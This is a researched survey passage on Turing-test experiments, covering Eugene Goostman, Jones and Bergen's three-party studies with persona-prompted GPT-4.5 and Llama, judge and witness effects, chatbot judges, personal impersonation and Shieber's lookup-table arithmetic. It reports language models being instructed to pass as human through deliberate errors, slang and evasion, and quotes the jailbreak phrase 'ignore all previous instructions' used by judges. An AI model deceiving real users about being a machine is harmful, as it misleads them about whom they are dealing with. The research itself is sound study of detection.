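The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did ask such questions. In *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"*, he asks an online version of the program whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, and it replies that it can't choose right now. It says a camel has "something between 2 and 4" legs. When Aaronson asks for a straightforward answer about ants, it repeats the same estimate word for word. One of his readers asked it in Ukrainian where it lived, and reported that it couldn't understand the question.

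Shieber quoted this conversation in his 2014 rebuttal. He argued that almost everything Goostman did dated back to ELIZA, including swapping pronouns, responding to keywords and making vague remarks when nothing else fitted. He considered it no better than many other chatbots, and saw its pose as a child with limited English as another old trick, which gave it an excuse for poor answers.

Warwick and Shah object that chatting with a program you already know is a program isn't a Turing test. They have some reason to suspect hindsight, because a group of Oxford philosophers who took part in the 2008 contest wrote that the machines were easy to spot, but had identified the witnesses correctly in only five of their nine tests. Still, Aaronson's questions would have worked just as well if he hadn't known what he was talking to. Veselov seems to agree, since Aaronson quotes him as saying that the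 conditions of the contest "made it simpler" and that there was "no scientific breakthrough".

They also defend deflection as human behaviour, and note that politicians are good at it. People do deflect, but a politician who dodges a question about camels could answer it if pressed, and Goostman could not. Five minutes of polite chat gave the judges little chance to notice the difference.

Their main defence is that passing the test has nothing to do with human-level intelligence and shows only that a machine can fool people in a short conversation. This makes it easier to accept that Goostman passed, but much harder to see why passing was a historic milestone. By 2016 the organisers were more cautious, and denied on the Cambridge University Press blog that anyone had passed the test "in the sense that Turing would have envisaged".

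*The importance of being Eugene* (2014) interprets the 33% more moderately, as "a modest improvement" in chatbots' ability to engage fluently with people. That may be right, since Veselov's team had recently improved the part of the program that managed the dialogue. But the score is weak evidence of improvement, because one or two judges could account for the whole increase since 2012.

Extending the line from 25% in 2008 to 33% in 2014 would have predicted a score of 50% in about 2026, close to when language models reached it. The match was a coincidence, because developers built those models by training them on enormous amounts of text, not by adding more jokes and changes of subject to programs like Goostman.

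## Language models at and above the 50 per cent mark

Language models hold far better conversations than Goostman did, but they too have done best with a character to play. Jones and Bergen tried GPT-4 with different prompts in the 2023 experiment on their website, and the best prompt had a fooling rate of 49.7%. Their 2024 prompt told GPT-4 to be young and "kind of sassy", pretty bad at maths, and unafraid to admit how little it knew. With this character GPT-4 scored 54%, and the later GPT-4o reached 77% in a follow-up with students. Temtsin and colleagues see a resemblance between this character and Goostman's.

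Those were two-party tests. A machine first reached the 50% mark of a three-party test in an experiment that Jones and Bergen released in 2025 and published in full in May 2026.

### The three-party experiment

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw both conversations side by side, sent the first message in each, and had up to five minutes before choosing the human. Messages were limited to 300 characters. The software delayed the machines' replies according to message length, so that judges couldn't identify them by their speed. Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the Prolific games to see whether the students' results would replicate with other people.

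Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, in two versions each. The version without a persona still had instructions telling the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. These instructions also included recent news and facts that the participants would know, such as the current psychology courses. The other version added the persona prompt, which Jones and Bergen had chosen after a preliminary study of five prompts and seven models. GPT-4o without a persona and ELIZA served as baselines.

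In a later experiment, 205 people from Prolific played games that always ran for the full 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. The table gives the results of all 1,023 short games and 396 long ones. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals that treat every game as independent.

| AI witness | Time limit | Games | Win rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% | 67–78% |
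| Llama 3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 247 | 56% | 50–62% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 123 | 38% | 30–47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 141 | 36% | 28–44% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 133 | 23% | 17–31% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 125 | 21% | 15–30% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% | 51–67% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 151 | 56% | 48–63% |
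| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 95 | 17% | 11–26% |

### "Not below chance" and "above chance"

The main hypothesis was that judges would do no better than guessing against the models with a persona. In practice, a model passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, which is a fairly weak standard. Llama 3.1 with the persona met it among the students by winning 49 of 108 games (45%), but its true win rate could have been as low as 36%. Even GPT-4.5 without the persona met it among the Prolific judges, with 42%, although it failed among the students, with 28%. It played only 76 games on Prolific, so 31 wins (41%) would have been enough.

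ELIZA tested whether the judges could detect a machine at all, and they did so in 77% of the short games. But ELIZA is easy to detect, and judges who can spot it might still miss a subtler machine. GPT-4.5 without the persona is a better check. The students identified it in 72% of games, so they could recognise a modern language model without a persona. Each judge faced one baseline, one model without a persona, and both models with one, so a separate group of careless judges can't explain the high scores.

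A win rate significantly above 50% avoids this weakness, since careless judges would only pull the score towards 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona was above 50% in both groups (p < 0.001 for each). GPT-5's 59% is borderline, because its p-value rises from 0.023 to 0.05 after correction for multiple tests. Llama 3.1 was above chance in the short games on Prolific, but not among the students or in the long games.

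A score above 50% also means that judges misread a real difference between the witnesses. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of readout, as opposed to a failure of encoding, in which the text contains no information about who wrote it.

### What the judges asked

Judges could ask anything, but few made much use of that freedom. Besides making small talk, they most often asked about opinions, emotions, humour and experiences, which they did in half the games. Judges asked whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and in 13% they tested whether the witness was aware of its situation, for example by asking about the weather.

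Judges were most often right in games where they typed something bizarre or used a "jailbreak", a command such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to override a model's prompt. Judges rarely did either. Jones and Bergen can't say whether these methods exposed the machines or whether better judges happened to use them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. They suggest this is because the models' training data include a lot of writing about experiences like being in love.

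Some of the reasons judges gave for their verdicts were also more reliable than others. Judges who cited how a witness handled questions, such as always asking the question back, tended to be right.

### Does the persona prompt undermine the pass?

Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 were practically tied. Adding it raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points and Llama's by only 18, which opened a large gap between them. Rankings by win rate therefore depend on the prompt as well as on the other test conditions.

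In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, his reply to the 2025 release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees the persona's importance as evidence that the models succeeded largely through tricks. He points out that ELIZA beat ChatGPT when ChatGPT had no persona, and that the model had to be coached to sound like a slangy young introvert. He compares this to Goostman, another case where a program used human mannerisms, people credited it with more intelligence than it had, and headlines announced a milestone. He says Goostman contributed nothing of lasting value to AI, but accepts that today's models are better systems. Still, he thinks that fooling people for a few minutes shows how gullible people are, and that a trained judge with hours to spare would be much harder to fool.

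His comparison with ELIZA is weaker than it sounds. ELIZA's lead over GPT-4o was two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4.5 without a persona scored 13 points more than ELIZA. Jones and Bergen found that this 13-point difference was not significant in either group of judges, but it is just significant if the groups are combined (p ≈ 0.03). ELIZA also had a persona, because Jones and Bergen ran it with the script that makes it talk like a psychotherapist. Comparing ELIZA with GPT-4.5 when both have personas is at least as fair, and gives 23% against 73%.

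Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a prompt doesn't undermine the result, because every AI system needs some kind of programming or instruction. ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules that a person wrote. They add that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt, and that this wouldn't substantively change the conclusion. In support, they cite *HAL* (2026), a project to make language models more human-like through training. *HAL* uses transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiment. Language models judged 557 of the games and gave 2,735 reasons for their verdicts, many of them redundant. *HAL* drew up a list of human-like characteristics from these reasons.

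Jones and Bergen concede that the models' failure with the simpler prompt matters. The models were told that they were in a Turing test and had to seem human, but they didn't work out how. In UC San Diego's announcement, Bergen says the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". Jones and Bergen also acknowledge that they don't know how far the results depend on this particular prompt.

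They are right that a prompt is a legitimate part of a machine. If the question is whether any machine can pass a five-minute test, it makes no difference whether its developers put the slang in the training data or in the instructions. The prompt also can't explain the whole score, since Llama 3.1 had the same one and scored 17 points less than GPT-4.5. But Marcus's objection is strong against reading the score as a measure of a model's progress. Without the paragraph of instructions, GPT-4.5 scored 13 points more than ELIZA, and adding the instructions raised its score by more than that.

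### More human than people

Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can score above 50%, outdoing real people, by fitting the judge's idea of a person and by not fitting the judge's idea of an AI. They reject the objection that a machine that scores 73% has failed a test of indistinguishability. People also vary in how human they seem, and a machine could be more convincing than most of them, just as it could be a better poet.

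This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because every game had one human and one machine. To find out how unusual 73% is, an experimenter would need games in which both witnesses are people and the judge believes one is a machine. If some people regularly won 75% of those games, GPT-4.5 would be within the human range. If nobody won more than 60%, its score would be a sign that it wasn't human.

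The human witnesses also had no coaching. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. If so, its win rate would have been nearer 50 per cent.

GPT-5's 59% is closer to indistinguishability than GPT-4.5's 73%, but GPT-4.5 was mistaken for a human more often. As a measure of progress, the two scores could be read as showing that OpenAI's models had got better at imitating people or that they had got worse. The longer games also make the comparison unreliable.

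### One judge in 37

Temtsin and colleagues got almost the opposite result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. To follow Turing's 1950 instructions as closely as possible, they set no time limit and also ran the game in which a man imitates a woman. They excluded ten games because of server faults and misunderstandings, which left 37 games of each kind and 185 participants, who each played once. The judge sat in a separate room with two laptops, one for each witness, and gave the verdict by putting sticky notes marked "HUMAN" and "COMPUTER" on them.

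The machine, GPT-4-Turbo, fooled one judge (3%). The men fooled 21 of 37 (57%), which is not significantly different from chance. This roughly estimates the figure Turing left open, although with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 72%. The result suggests that his man-woman comparison sets a pass mark close to 50%.

The choice of benchmark can't explain why the two teams disagree. GPT-4-Turbo's 3% is below the men's score, the 50% standard and the 30% rule. GPT-4.5's 73% with its persona is above all three, although different people judged it.

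### Time, judges, model or prompt

Temtsin and colleagues suspect that the time limit affects the result. Their judges took 14 minutes on average to identify the machine, and they argue that people under time pressure may use simpler strategies. They also note that the models passed the 15-minute version by a smaller margin than GPT-4.5 had passed the five-minute version, and ask whether even longer games would change the outcome.

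Time probably explains only a small part of the gap. The 15-minute games lasted slightly longer than the average human-machine game in New Zealand, and GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 still won more than half of them. The four shortest New Zealand games, which took five minutes or less, all ended in correct verdicts. Only Llama 3.1 can be compared directly across the five- and 15-minute limits, because GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4.5. Its win rate among Prolific judges fell from 65% to 56%, which could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.11). In the five-minute games, judges were also more accurate against Llama when the game lasted longer. More time may well help judges, but a nine-point drop is much too small to explain a win rate of 3%.

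Differences between the judges are harder to rule out as an explanation. Neither team recruited experts, but the New Zealand judges practised beforehand, played only one game and were filmed in a laboratory. That may have made them more careful than people playing several games online. However, the San Diego students were good at identifying ELIZA and GPT-4o, with over 80% accuracy, and still picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over their fellow students in 69% of games.

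GPT-4-Turbo is an older model than GPT-4.5, and Temtsin and colleagues chose it over the standard GPT-4 because it was cheaper. The choice of model must account for some of the gap, but the GPT-4 family has done better in other tests. GPT-4's 54% in 2024 corresponds very roughly to a three-party win rate of 41%, and GPT-4o scored 21% without a persona.

That leaves the prompt, which seems to be a large part of the explanation. Under it, GPT-4-Turbo had to pose as a student at the University of Canterbury and answer "in formal language for up to two sentences", yet make frequent grammatical errors and leave out punctuation. Few students write like that in a chat. It also had to delay each answer to simulate typing, which a language model can't do by itself. Jones and Bergen used software to add the delay, and had their persona use slang instead of formal language.

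To separate these explanations properly, researchers would need to change one thing at a time, for example by giving GPT-4-Turbo the slangy persona in the New Zealand laboratory. Until they do, the result is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo with this prompt was easy to recognise, but weak evidence about language models in general. Temtsin and colleagues go further, suggesting that their finding may apply to other models and that such a rigorous test may not be worth repeating for several generations of models.

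### Other tests in 2026

Some recent machines are still easy to recognise. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and small, freely downloadable language models in group chats of four. After three minutes, everyone had to say who was human, and the 17 people were right 72% of the time. Every model had a prompt that gave it a personality, but this does little to disguise a model that talks too much. The models posted about 3.5 times as many messages as the people, and their messages were on average more than three times as long as the people's, which averaged 5.3 words. Voices may also make machines recognisable. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that converse in speech, human judges were right 73% of the time.

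*Cultural Competence in Context* tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, in Finnish. The researchers expected it to fail because Finnish is much rarer than English in training data and its everyday spoken form is very different from the formal one. The 36 participants had no time limit, and their sessions lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. About as many of them still got the final verdict wrong as right, which counts against the idea that models pass only because judges have to hurry. This evidence isn't decisive, because each participant was also answering someone else's questions, and judges completed only about five rounds of questions on average.

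The judges relied heavily on a cue that no longer worked. In 23 of the 178 rounds they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign that a witness was human, and they were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge took the machine for the human because of a missing comma and a slang verb form, passing over a person whose advice to their ten-year-old self was to exercise more and buy Bitcoin at 18. This fits Jones and Bergen's account, in which a machine gains by doing what judges think machines can't do.

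The Finnish researchers also reduced their own influence on the prompt by describing the experiment to the model and asking it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. They used its answer with one addition, an instruction to match the length of the human witness's reply. This probably helped, since it removed the clue that had been obvious in the group chats. The model came up with the rest of the prompt itself, which Bergen had doubted that models could do, but only because the researchers asked it to.

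This weakens Marcus's complaint that people have to coach the models, but the tricks remain, because the model's output included many of the same ones. Its suggested persona was a casual young adult who writes short, imperfect sentences, forgets details, makes jokes and sometimes gives evasive answers.

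## How judges and human opponents change the score

In the three-party experiment by Jones and Bergen, Llama 3.1 used the same persona with two groups of people, winning 45% of its games with San Diego undergraduates and 65% with online workers from Prolific. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.002). By these scores, the model was slightly less convincing than a real person in the undergraduate games and considerably more convincing in the Prolific games.

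### Students and online workers

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) treats the students and the Prolific workers as independent populations. The students' shared background is a plausible reason for the difference between the groups. Two students at the same university can talk about lecturers, exams and places to eat, details a machine would have to make up, while two Prolific workers may have little in common. The model's instructions mentioned some current psychology courses, but they couldn't cover everything that students on one campus know. The students also spent their days with people about the persona's age, so they may have been better at noticing slang that was slightly off.

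The students also did better against other machines. They identified GPT-4.5 without its persona in 72% of games, compared with 58% for the Prolific workers. That fits the shared-background explanation, but it would also fit if the students were better judges. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), which reused the transcripts, reports that an exit survey found no consistent link between accuracy and age, knowledge of language models or frequency of chatbot use. So the students probably didn't win more often just because they were young or used to chatbots.

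The experiment can't settle the question, because each group supplied both its own judges and its own human witnesses. Perhaps the Prolific workers judged just as well but made duller opponents. To find out, an experimenter would have to let students judge Prolific workers and Prolific workers judge students.

### Lay judges and AI experts

*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) compares several kinds of judge. It is the final version of the work that introduced detectability. In the study, 636 people and 37 AI systems supplied answers in six tasks: captioning images, associating words, conversing, naming the main colour of an image, listing the objects in it, and looking around it while a device tracked their gaze. Then 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges judged, in 72,191 tests, whether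 an answer came from a person or a machine.

In the conversation task, the human judges' sex and education did not significantly affect their accuracy. Judges in the laboratory were slightly more accurate than those online, though not in the captioning or word tasks. The topic of conversation mattered more, with detectability at 0.60 for technology and 0.53 for music.

Zhang and colleagues also recruited 33 AI experts, who recognised more of the machines' answers than other judges did but were no better at recognising people's answers. This is good evidence that the experts were more skilled, because judges who were only more suspicious would also have mistaken more people for machines. A machine's fooling rate will therefore fall when experts replace ordinary judges, while the human score it should be compared with will stay about the same.

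The experts' advantage seems hard to acquire quickly. When Zhang and colleagues told ordinary judges after each practice trial whether they had been right, the judges' slight improvement was not statistically significant. Telling judges that half of the answers came from people didn't help either.

Zhang and colleagues found minimal correlation between standard performance scores for image captions and how well judges thought machines imitated people. Because judges vary so much, an experimenter might prefer the standard scores, which need no judges and measure how far a machine's caption overlaps with captions that people wrote. A model called GIT scored higher on these measures than one called BLIP, but judges found BLIP the better imitator.

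The paper explains this with the example of a dog so well hidden that people take it for a wolf. A machine that also answers "wolf" is wrong, but it is imitating people well. The explanation is persuasive, but the comparison covers only nine captioning models. Nobody can run the same check on conversation, because it has no agreed score for correct answers.

### Trained classifiers

Zhang and colleagues got more accurate verdicts from support vector machines, simple programs that learn from labelled examples to separate two classes. A language model first turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its wording and meaning. The support vector machines then learned which combinations of numbers usually came from human answers.

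In the conversation task, the classifier correctly identified 65% of the human sentences and 67% of the machine ones, for a detectability of 0.66. The human judges scored 0.565, although they read whole conversations and the classifier was given one sentence at a time. For captions, the classifier scored 0.775 and the human judges 0.565, even though the classifier was not given the images.

Much of the classifier's advantage came from training on more examples. When Zhang and colleagues gave it only as many labelled examples as people had received in the feedback experiment, it did about as well as people on conversation. It did slightly worse than people when they tested it on machines missing from its training examples, apparently because it had learned patterns specific to particular machines rather than a general difference between machines and humans.

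Changing the judge can also reverse the ranking of machines. Meta's Blenderbot was the hardest chatbot for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to whether the whole conversation makes sense and miss statistical patterns in single sentences.

### Chatbots as judges

Chatbots can be far worse judges than these simple classifiers. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. The study, from Paris Cité University, appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*. *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026) reports three detections in 238 tests, but that total apparently includes conversations with people. The numbers fit a design in which each of the seven chatbots judged 20 people once (140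 tests) and all seven chatbots under two different prompts (98 tests).

Each judge could ask up to ten questions before giving a verdict and a probability. The chatbots received either a minimal prompt to hide that they were AI and sound human, or a detailed prompt to keep a consistent personality, reply briefly and make occasional small mistakes. All three detections occurred under the minimal prompt, where the detection rate was 6.1%.

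According to Müller, these judges gave AI participants an average probability of 88% of being human and real people only 78%, a significant difference. The judges were not merely too trusting, since they distinguished between the two groups, but in the wrong direction. However, the people were all members of the research group and may not write the way most people chat.

The judges' questions help to explain the result. Judges asked most often about feelings (14% of questions), memories (13%) and behaviour (11%), and the reasons they gave most often for their verdicts were how authentic the personality seemed (26%) and how believable the emotions were (25%). Language models are trained on many human accounts of feelings and memories, so they can answer such questions well. In the rare cases where a judge caught an AI, the main clue was that its answers were conspicuously structured and uniform,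 which is the kind of pattern a trained classifier checks for from the start.

All seven chatbots date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones do better. Hager and colleagues gave a range of automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute games by Jones and Bergen and asked which conversation in each pair was with the human witness. Every judge read the same transcripts, so any difference in the machines' win rate comes from the judges.

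| Judge | Correct choices | Machines' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial AI detector | 89% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 24% |
| People who had played the games | 55% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 52% |
| DetectGPT, an older AI detector | 46% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 60% |

The format helped the chatbot judges because a judge who has to choose between two transcripts can't call everyone human, as the judges in Paris nearly did. The best chatbot judges were also newer than the machines they were judging, and Hager and colleagues think they may have seen text by those machines during training. Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged conversations poorly without examples, but after reading one labelled conversation it recognised 59% of the people and 56% of the machines.

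Persona prompts still made the chatbot judges less accurate. Opus 4.6 was right in 96% of games against machines without a persona and 59% against machines with one. The human judges' accuracy also fell, from 69% to 40%. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed, because it relies on how probable each word would be for a language model. A persona changes what the machine claims about itself and how casually it writes, but evidently leaves much of the pattern in those probabilities intact.

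ELIZA had the opposite effect. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified it every time, while GPTZero did so 59% of the time. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's phrases himself, so they presumably lack the traces of a language model. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general. A statistical method doesn't guarantee success either, since DetectGPT did no better than guessing.

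Other experiments confirm that a chatbot cannot safely replace a human judge. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read transcripts of earlier Turing tests. Both models, like people who only read the transcripts, were less accurate than the people who had asked the questions, and overall these readers did worse than chance. In the group chats run by Di Maio and colleagues, AI judges were worse than people, whichever model they used. The nine AI judges in *Human or Machine?* averaged 45% accuracy on spoken conversations, compared with 73% for people. Several labeled nearly every conversation as human, while another tended to label them as machine.

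Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 judged more accurately than GPT-4, but that people had better insight into how they had reached their verdicts. An AI judge's explanation may therefore be a poor guide to what gave the machine away, even when the verdict is right.

The best detector is not necessarily the best judge of conversation. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, GPTZero would give the machines a win rate of 11%, mostly because of patterns that people don't notice. Those patterns are useful for catching bots, but one that no person can perceive is hardly a failure of conversation. In 1996, Watt proposed an "inverted" Turing test, which a machine passes if it judges as well as people do. By that standard, GPT-5.4-mini came closest to passing, with 55%, and GPTZero missed because it was too accurate. Human judges still seem the natural choice for measuring progress toward human-level conversation,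 but a cheap automated judge could help if experimenters first checked that it ranked machines in the same order as people do.

### The confederate effect

Judges also mistake people for machines. This is the reverse of the ELIZA effect and is called the *confederate effect*, after the "confederates", the hidden people in the Loebner Prize contests. In 1991, three of the ten judges thought the woman answering questions about Shakespeare was a program. Shieber reports that one of them didn't think a human would know so much about Shakespeare. In 2003, nine judges each rated two people, and four of the 18 ratings were "definitely a machine". One judge gave that rating to both people.

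The woman in 1991 seemed mechanical because she knew too much, while Suzette's human opponent in 2010 seemed mechanical for being too vague. Whether someone seems mechanical depends on the judge's idea of a machine. A judge who has used modern chatbots may suspect long, well-informed answers, while a judge in 1991 might have had more reason to suspect irrelevant ones.

It isn't clear that people can produce the effect on purpose. In a live three-party test by Zhang and colleagues, some of the human witnesses tried to imitate a machine, but the judges still identified everyone correctly. The machine was GPT-3.5, whose replies sometimes disclosed that it was an AI, so the judges may not have needed to look closely at the people. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a version of Llama 3 without safeguards, judges made mistakes, but the human witnesses in that test may not have been trying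 to imitate a machine.

A weak human witness raises the machine's score in a three-party test because the judge has to choose one of the two as the human. Suppose that an ordinary person seems one standard deviation more human than the machine. By the formula for d′, the machine will win 24% of its games. If the person is bored and types short replies, the difference may shrink to 0.2 standard deviations, and the same machine will win 44%. Against a person who seems 0.3 standard deviations less human than the machine, it will win 58%, even though its replies haven't improved.

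In a two-party test, a dull person in another conversation doesn't change the machine's fooling rate, but does change how it compares with the human rate. If judges call the machine human 50% of the time and people human 75% of the time, the machine's relative score is 0.67 and its d′ is 0.67. If judges call duller people human only 60% of the time, the relative score rises to 0.83 and d′ falls to 0.25, both of which make the machine look better. Experimenters who want to avoid overstating the machine's performance therefore need human witnesses who understand the task and have a reason to do it well, such as a payment for convincing the judge.

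### Millions of games

"Human or Not" was an online game that the Israeli company AI21 Labs ran in 2023. Players chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or one of several language models playing a persona, then guessed which it was. Alvy (2023), in *Los ChatGPT de moda todavía no son «inteligentes»*, put the number of tests at 10 million. Wellyanto and colleagues report that more than 1.5 million people took part, guessing correctly in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of games against a bot.

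The bots therefore fooled players about 40% of the time. Players must have been right more than 68% of the time when their partner was human. If half of the games were against bots, players would have identified human partners correctly 76% of the time and mistaken about a quarter of them for machines.

With so many games, chance hardly affects the result, but the sample's size doesn't make the players representative or their verdicts comparable with those from other experiments. The players chose to take part, had only two minutes, and served as one another's human witnesses. GPT-4's fooling rate of 54% in the 2024 experiment by Jones and Bergen is 14 points higher than the bots' 40%, but there is no way to tell how much of that difference comes from the model.

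### Imitating a particular person

*Who are you?* (November 2026), by Wellyanto and colleagues, introduces a harder version of the Turing test called the Personal Imitation Game, in which the judge has to tell someone they know from an impersonator. To win, a machine has to sound like a person whose jokes and habits the judge already knows, so posing as a typical young internet user no longer works.

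Both players chat with the judge in the same room for up to ten minutes. The researchers set a topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, to prevent questions like what the judge gave the target for their last birthday. They first ran the game with ten groups of three people who knew one another, to see how people impersonate their friends and which clues give them away. The judges relied on writing style, personality and biographical facts.

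The researchers then built a system to impersonate one of themselves, using a language model that could search ten years of that person's private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues acted as judges. When the system competed with the real person, the judges picked the system in 7 of 20 rounds (35%). In another ten rounds, the system took the real person's place and competed with a friend who was also impersonating that person. The judges picked the system in 7 (70%).

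The same system scored twice as high against a human impersonator as against the person it was imitating. This is consistent with the opponent affecting the score, but the samples are tiny. Neither score differs significantly from 50%, as Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge, and the difference between the two scores could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). The system also imitated only one person, so the results could depend on how distinctive that person's messages are.

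The design is still an improvement for some purposes because it compares the machine with people attempting the same imitation, which is close to Turing's own comparison with the man-woman game. It also exposes a weakness of the ordinary test, since a model can be good at sounding like people in general but poor at imitating a particular person. Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies of "digital twins", models built from a person's answers to more than 500 questions. The twins' answers correlated only weakly with those of the people they represented (r = 0.20).

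How well the judge knows the person being imitated should affect the score at least as much as the opponent does. Wellyanto and colleagues describe a separate experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which judges ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from a particular volunteer. The machines did far better with strangers than with the volunteer's acquaintances, who could usually tell that something was wrong. What the judge and the person have in common seems to matter a lot, as with Llama's scores among students and online workers.

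### What two scores need in common

The safest way to compare two machines is to test them in the same experiment, assigning judges and human witnesses to them at random. The people's peculiarities then affect both scores about equally. The judges' instructions, pay, practice and time limit should be the same for both machines, as should the witnesses' instructions. Recruiting both panels from the same website in different years is not enough, because people's ideas about AI change.

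When the scores come from separate experiments, a baseline machine can help compare them. If both panels met the same version of ELIZA and one detected it much more often, that panel was probably stricter or had more convincing human witnesses. But the baseline should resemble the machines under test. GPTZero would look like a poor detector if judged by its results on ELIZA, but it was the best at recognising language models. A modern model with a fixed, simple prompt is a better baseline for judges who will face other modern models, as long as its developer keeps that version available.

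The published results should also include:

- how the experimenters recruited the judges, what the judges knew about AI, and whether they asked the questions themselves or only read transcripts;
- who the human witnesses were, what they had in common with the judges, and whether they had any incentive to seem human;
- the judges' verdicts on people as well as on machines, with separate results for each group of judges;
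- how many games each judge and each witness played, so that readers can see whether a few unusual people produced the score.

Some results will remain ambiguous even with this information. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, judges made 178 round-by-round assessments, of which 37% were right, 39% were wrong, and the rest were undecided. A very good imitator facing capable judges could produce these figures, but so could a less convincing one facing judges who trusted the wrong clues. Testing the same machine with a second panel, preferably one with experience of detecting AI, would help show which explanation is correct.

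## Longer and harder versions of the test

Most experimenters fix the conditions of a Turing test and count how often the judges are wrong. They could instead fix the pass mark and make the test harder until the machine fails. High jump is scored this way, by the greatest height an athlete clears. Experimenters could make the test harder by lengthening the conversation, choosing more skilled judges or letting the judges examine a wider range of abilities.

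### A machine with every reply in storage

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass any Turing test of up to an hour without doing any thinking. Its programmers write a reply to every possible opening remark, then to every remark that could follow, and so on for an hour of conversation. They choose the replies that a fictional Aunt Bertha might give. The machine only looks up the right reply, so it seems no more intelligent than a teleprinter that carries a person's messages.

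In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that a machine that works from stored replies is logically possible, but calculates how big it would have to be. The number of stored replies multiplies with every turn. If the judge could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, the machine would need 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second and 10³⁰ for the tenth.

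Shieber's estimate starts from the information content of English, about one bit per character or five bits per word. Each extra word therefore multiplies the number of plausible texts by about 2⁵, or 32, and the machine needs an entry for each one.

| Words from the judge | Texts the machine must cover | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10¹⁵ | |
| 40 | 10⁶⁰ | The Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms |
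| 60 | 10⁹⁰ | Lowest estimate of the universe's storage capacity, in bits |
| 80 | 10¹²⁰ | Estimate that includes gravity |
| 140 | 10²¹⁰ | Shieber's generous upper limit is 10²⁰⁰ |
| 800 | 10¹²⁰⁴ | |

Shieber calculates the upper limit on storage by taking the largest volume of the universe that could have affected us since the big bang and assuming that every smallest possible region of it stores one bit. This gives 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. Even a machine the size of the universe couldn't store a reply to everything a judge might say in 140 words, which take less than a minute to speak. If the limit were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, about 800 words would still be enough to rule out such a machine.

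Typing is slower than speaking. A judge who sends four ten-word messages in a five-minute test types only 40 words, which is below all of Shieber's limits. But the machine would still need ten billion times as many entries as the Earth has atoms, so the practical conclusion is the same.

### From a few questions to all of them

A judge asks only a few questions, and a machine could store the replies to those in very little space, so the size of the full table doesn't rule out a machine that relies on stored replies. Shieber therefore needs a way to infer from the machine's answers how it would handle the other questions the judge could have asked. He uses the *interactive proof*, a procedure from computer science that convinces a sceptic of a claim through a series of unpredictable challenges.

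In his example, someone claims that two large networks have different structures. The sceptic secretly picks one, scrambles its layout and asks the claimant which network it was. The claimant can always work out the answer if the structures differ, but can only guess if they are the same, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through ten rounds.

Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations, and a judge requires it to do so in at least 75% of *k* conversations chosen at random. Shieber shows that its chance of passing is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 140 million for 300. Shieber gives 1 in 10 billion for 300, apparently an arithmetical error. The error is harmless because the formula greatly overstates the chance of passing. The exact chance for 100 conversations is about 1 in 3.5 million.

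A machine that does well on the sample of conversations can almost certainly handle most others too. Even half of all possible conversations would be far too many to store in a table, so the machine can't be looking up its replies.

Shieber says his argument defeats only Block's objection and doesn't prove that a passing machine is intelligent. The argument also depends on judges choosing their questions unpredictably from everything they could ask. Real judges often make small talk, and Goostman's programmers did quite well by preparing for it. Shieber recognises a version of this problem in the "cooked demo", where the questioner keeps to subjects that the program handles well. An onlooker can't tell when a questioner has done this, so a good transcript is weaker evidence for its readers than for an honest judge who asked the questions.

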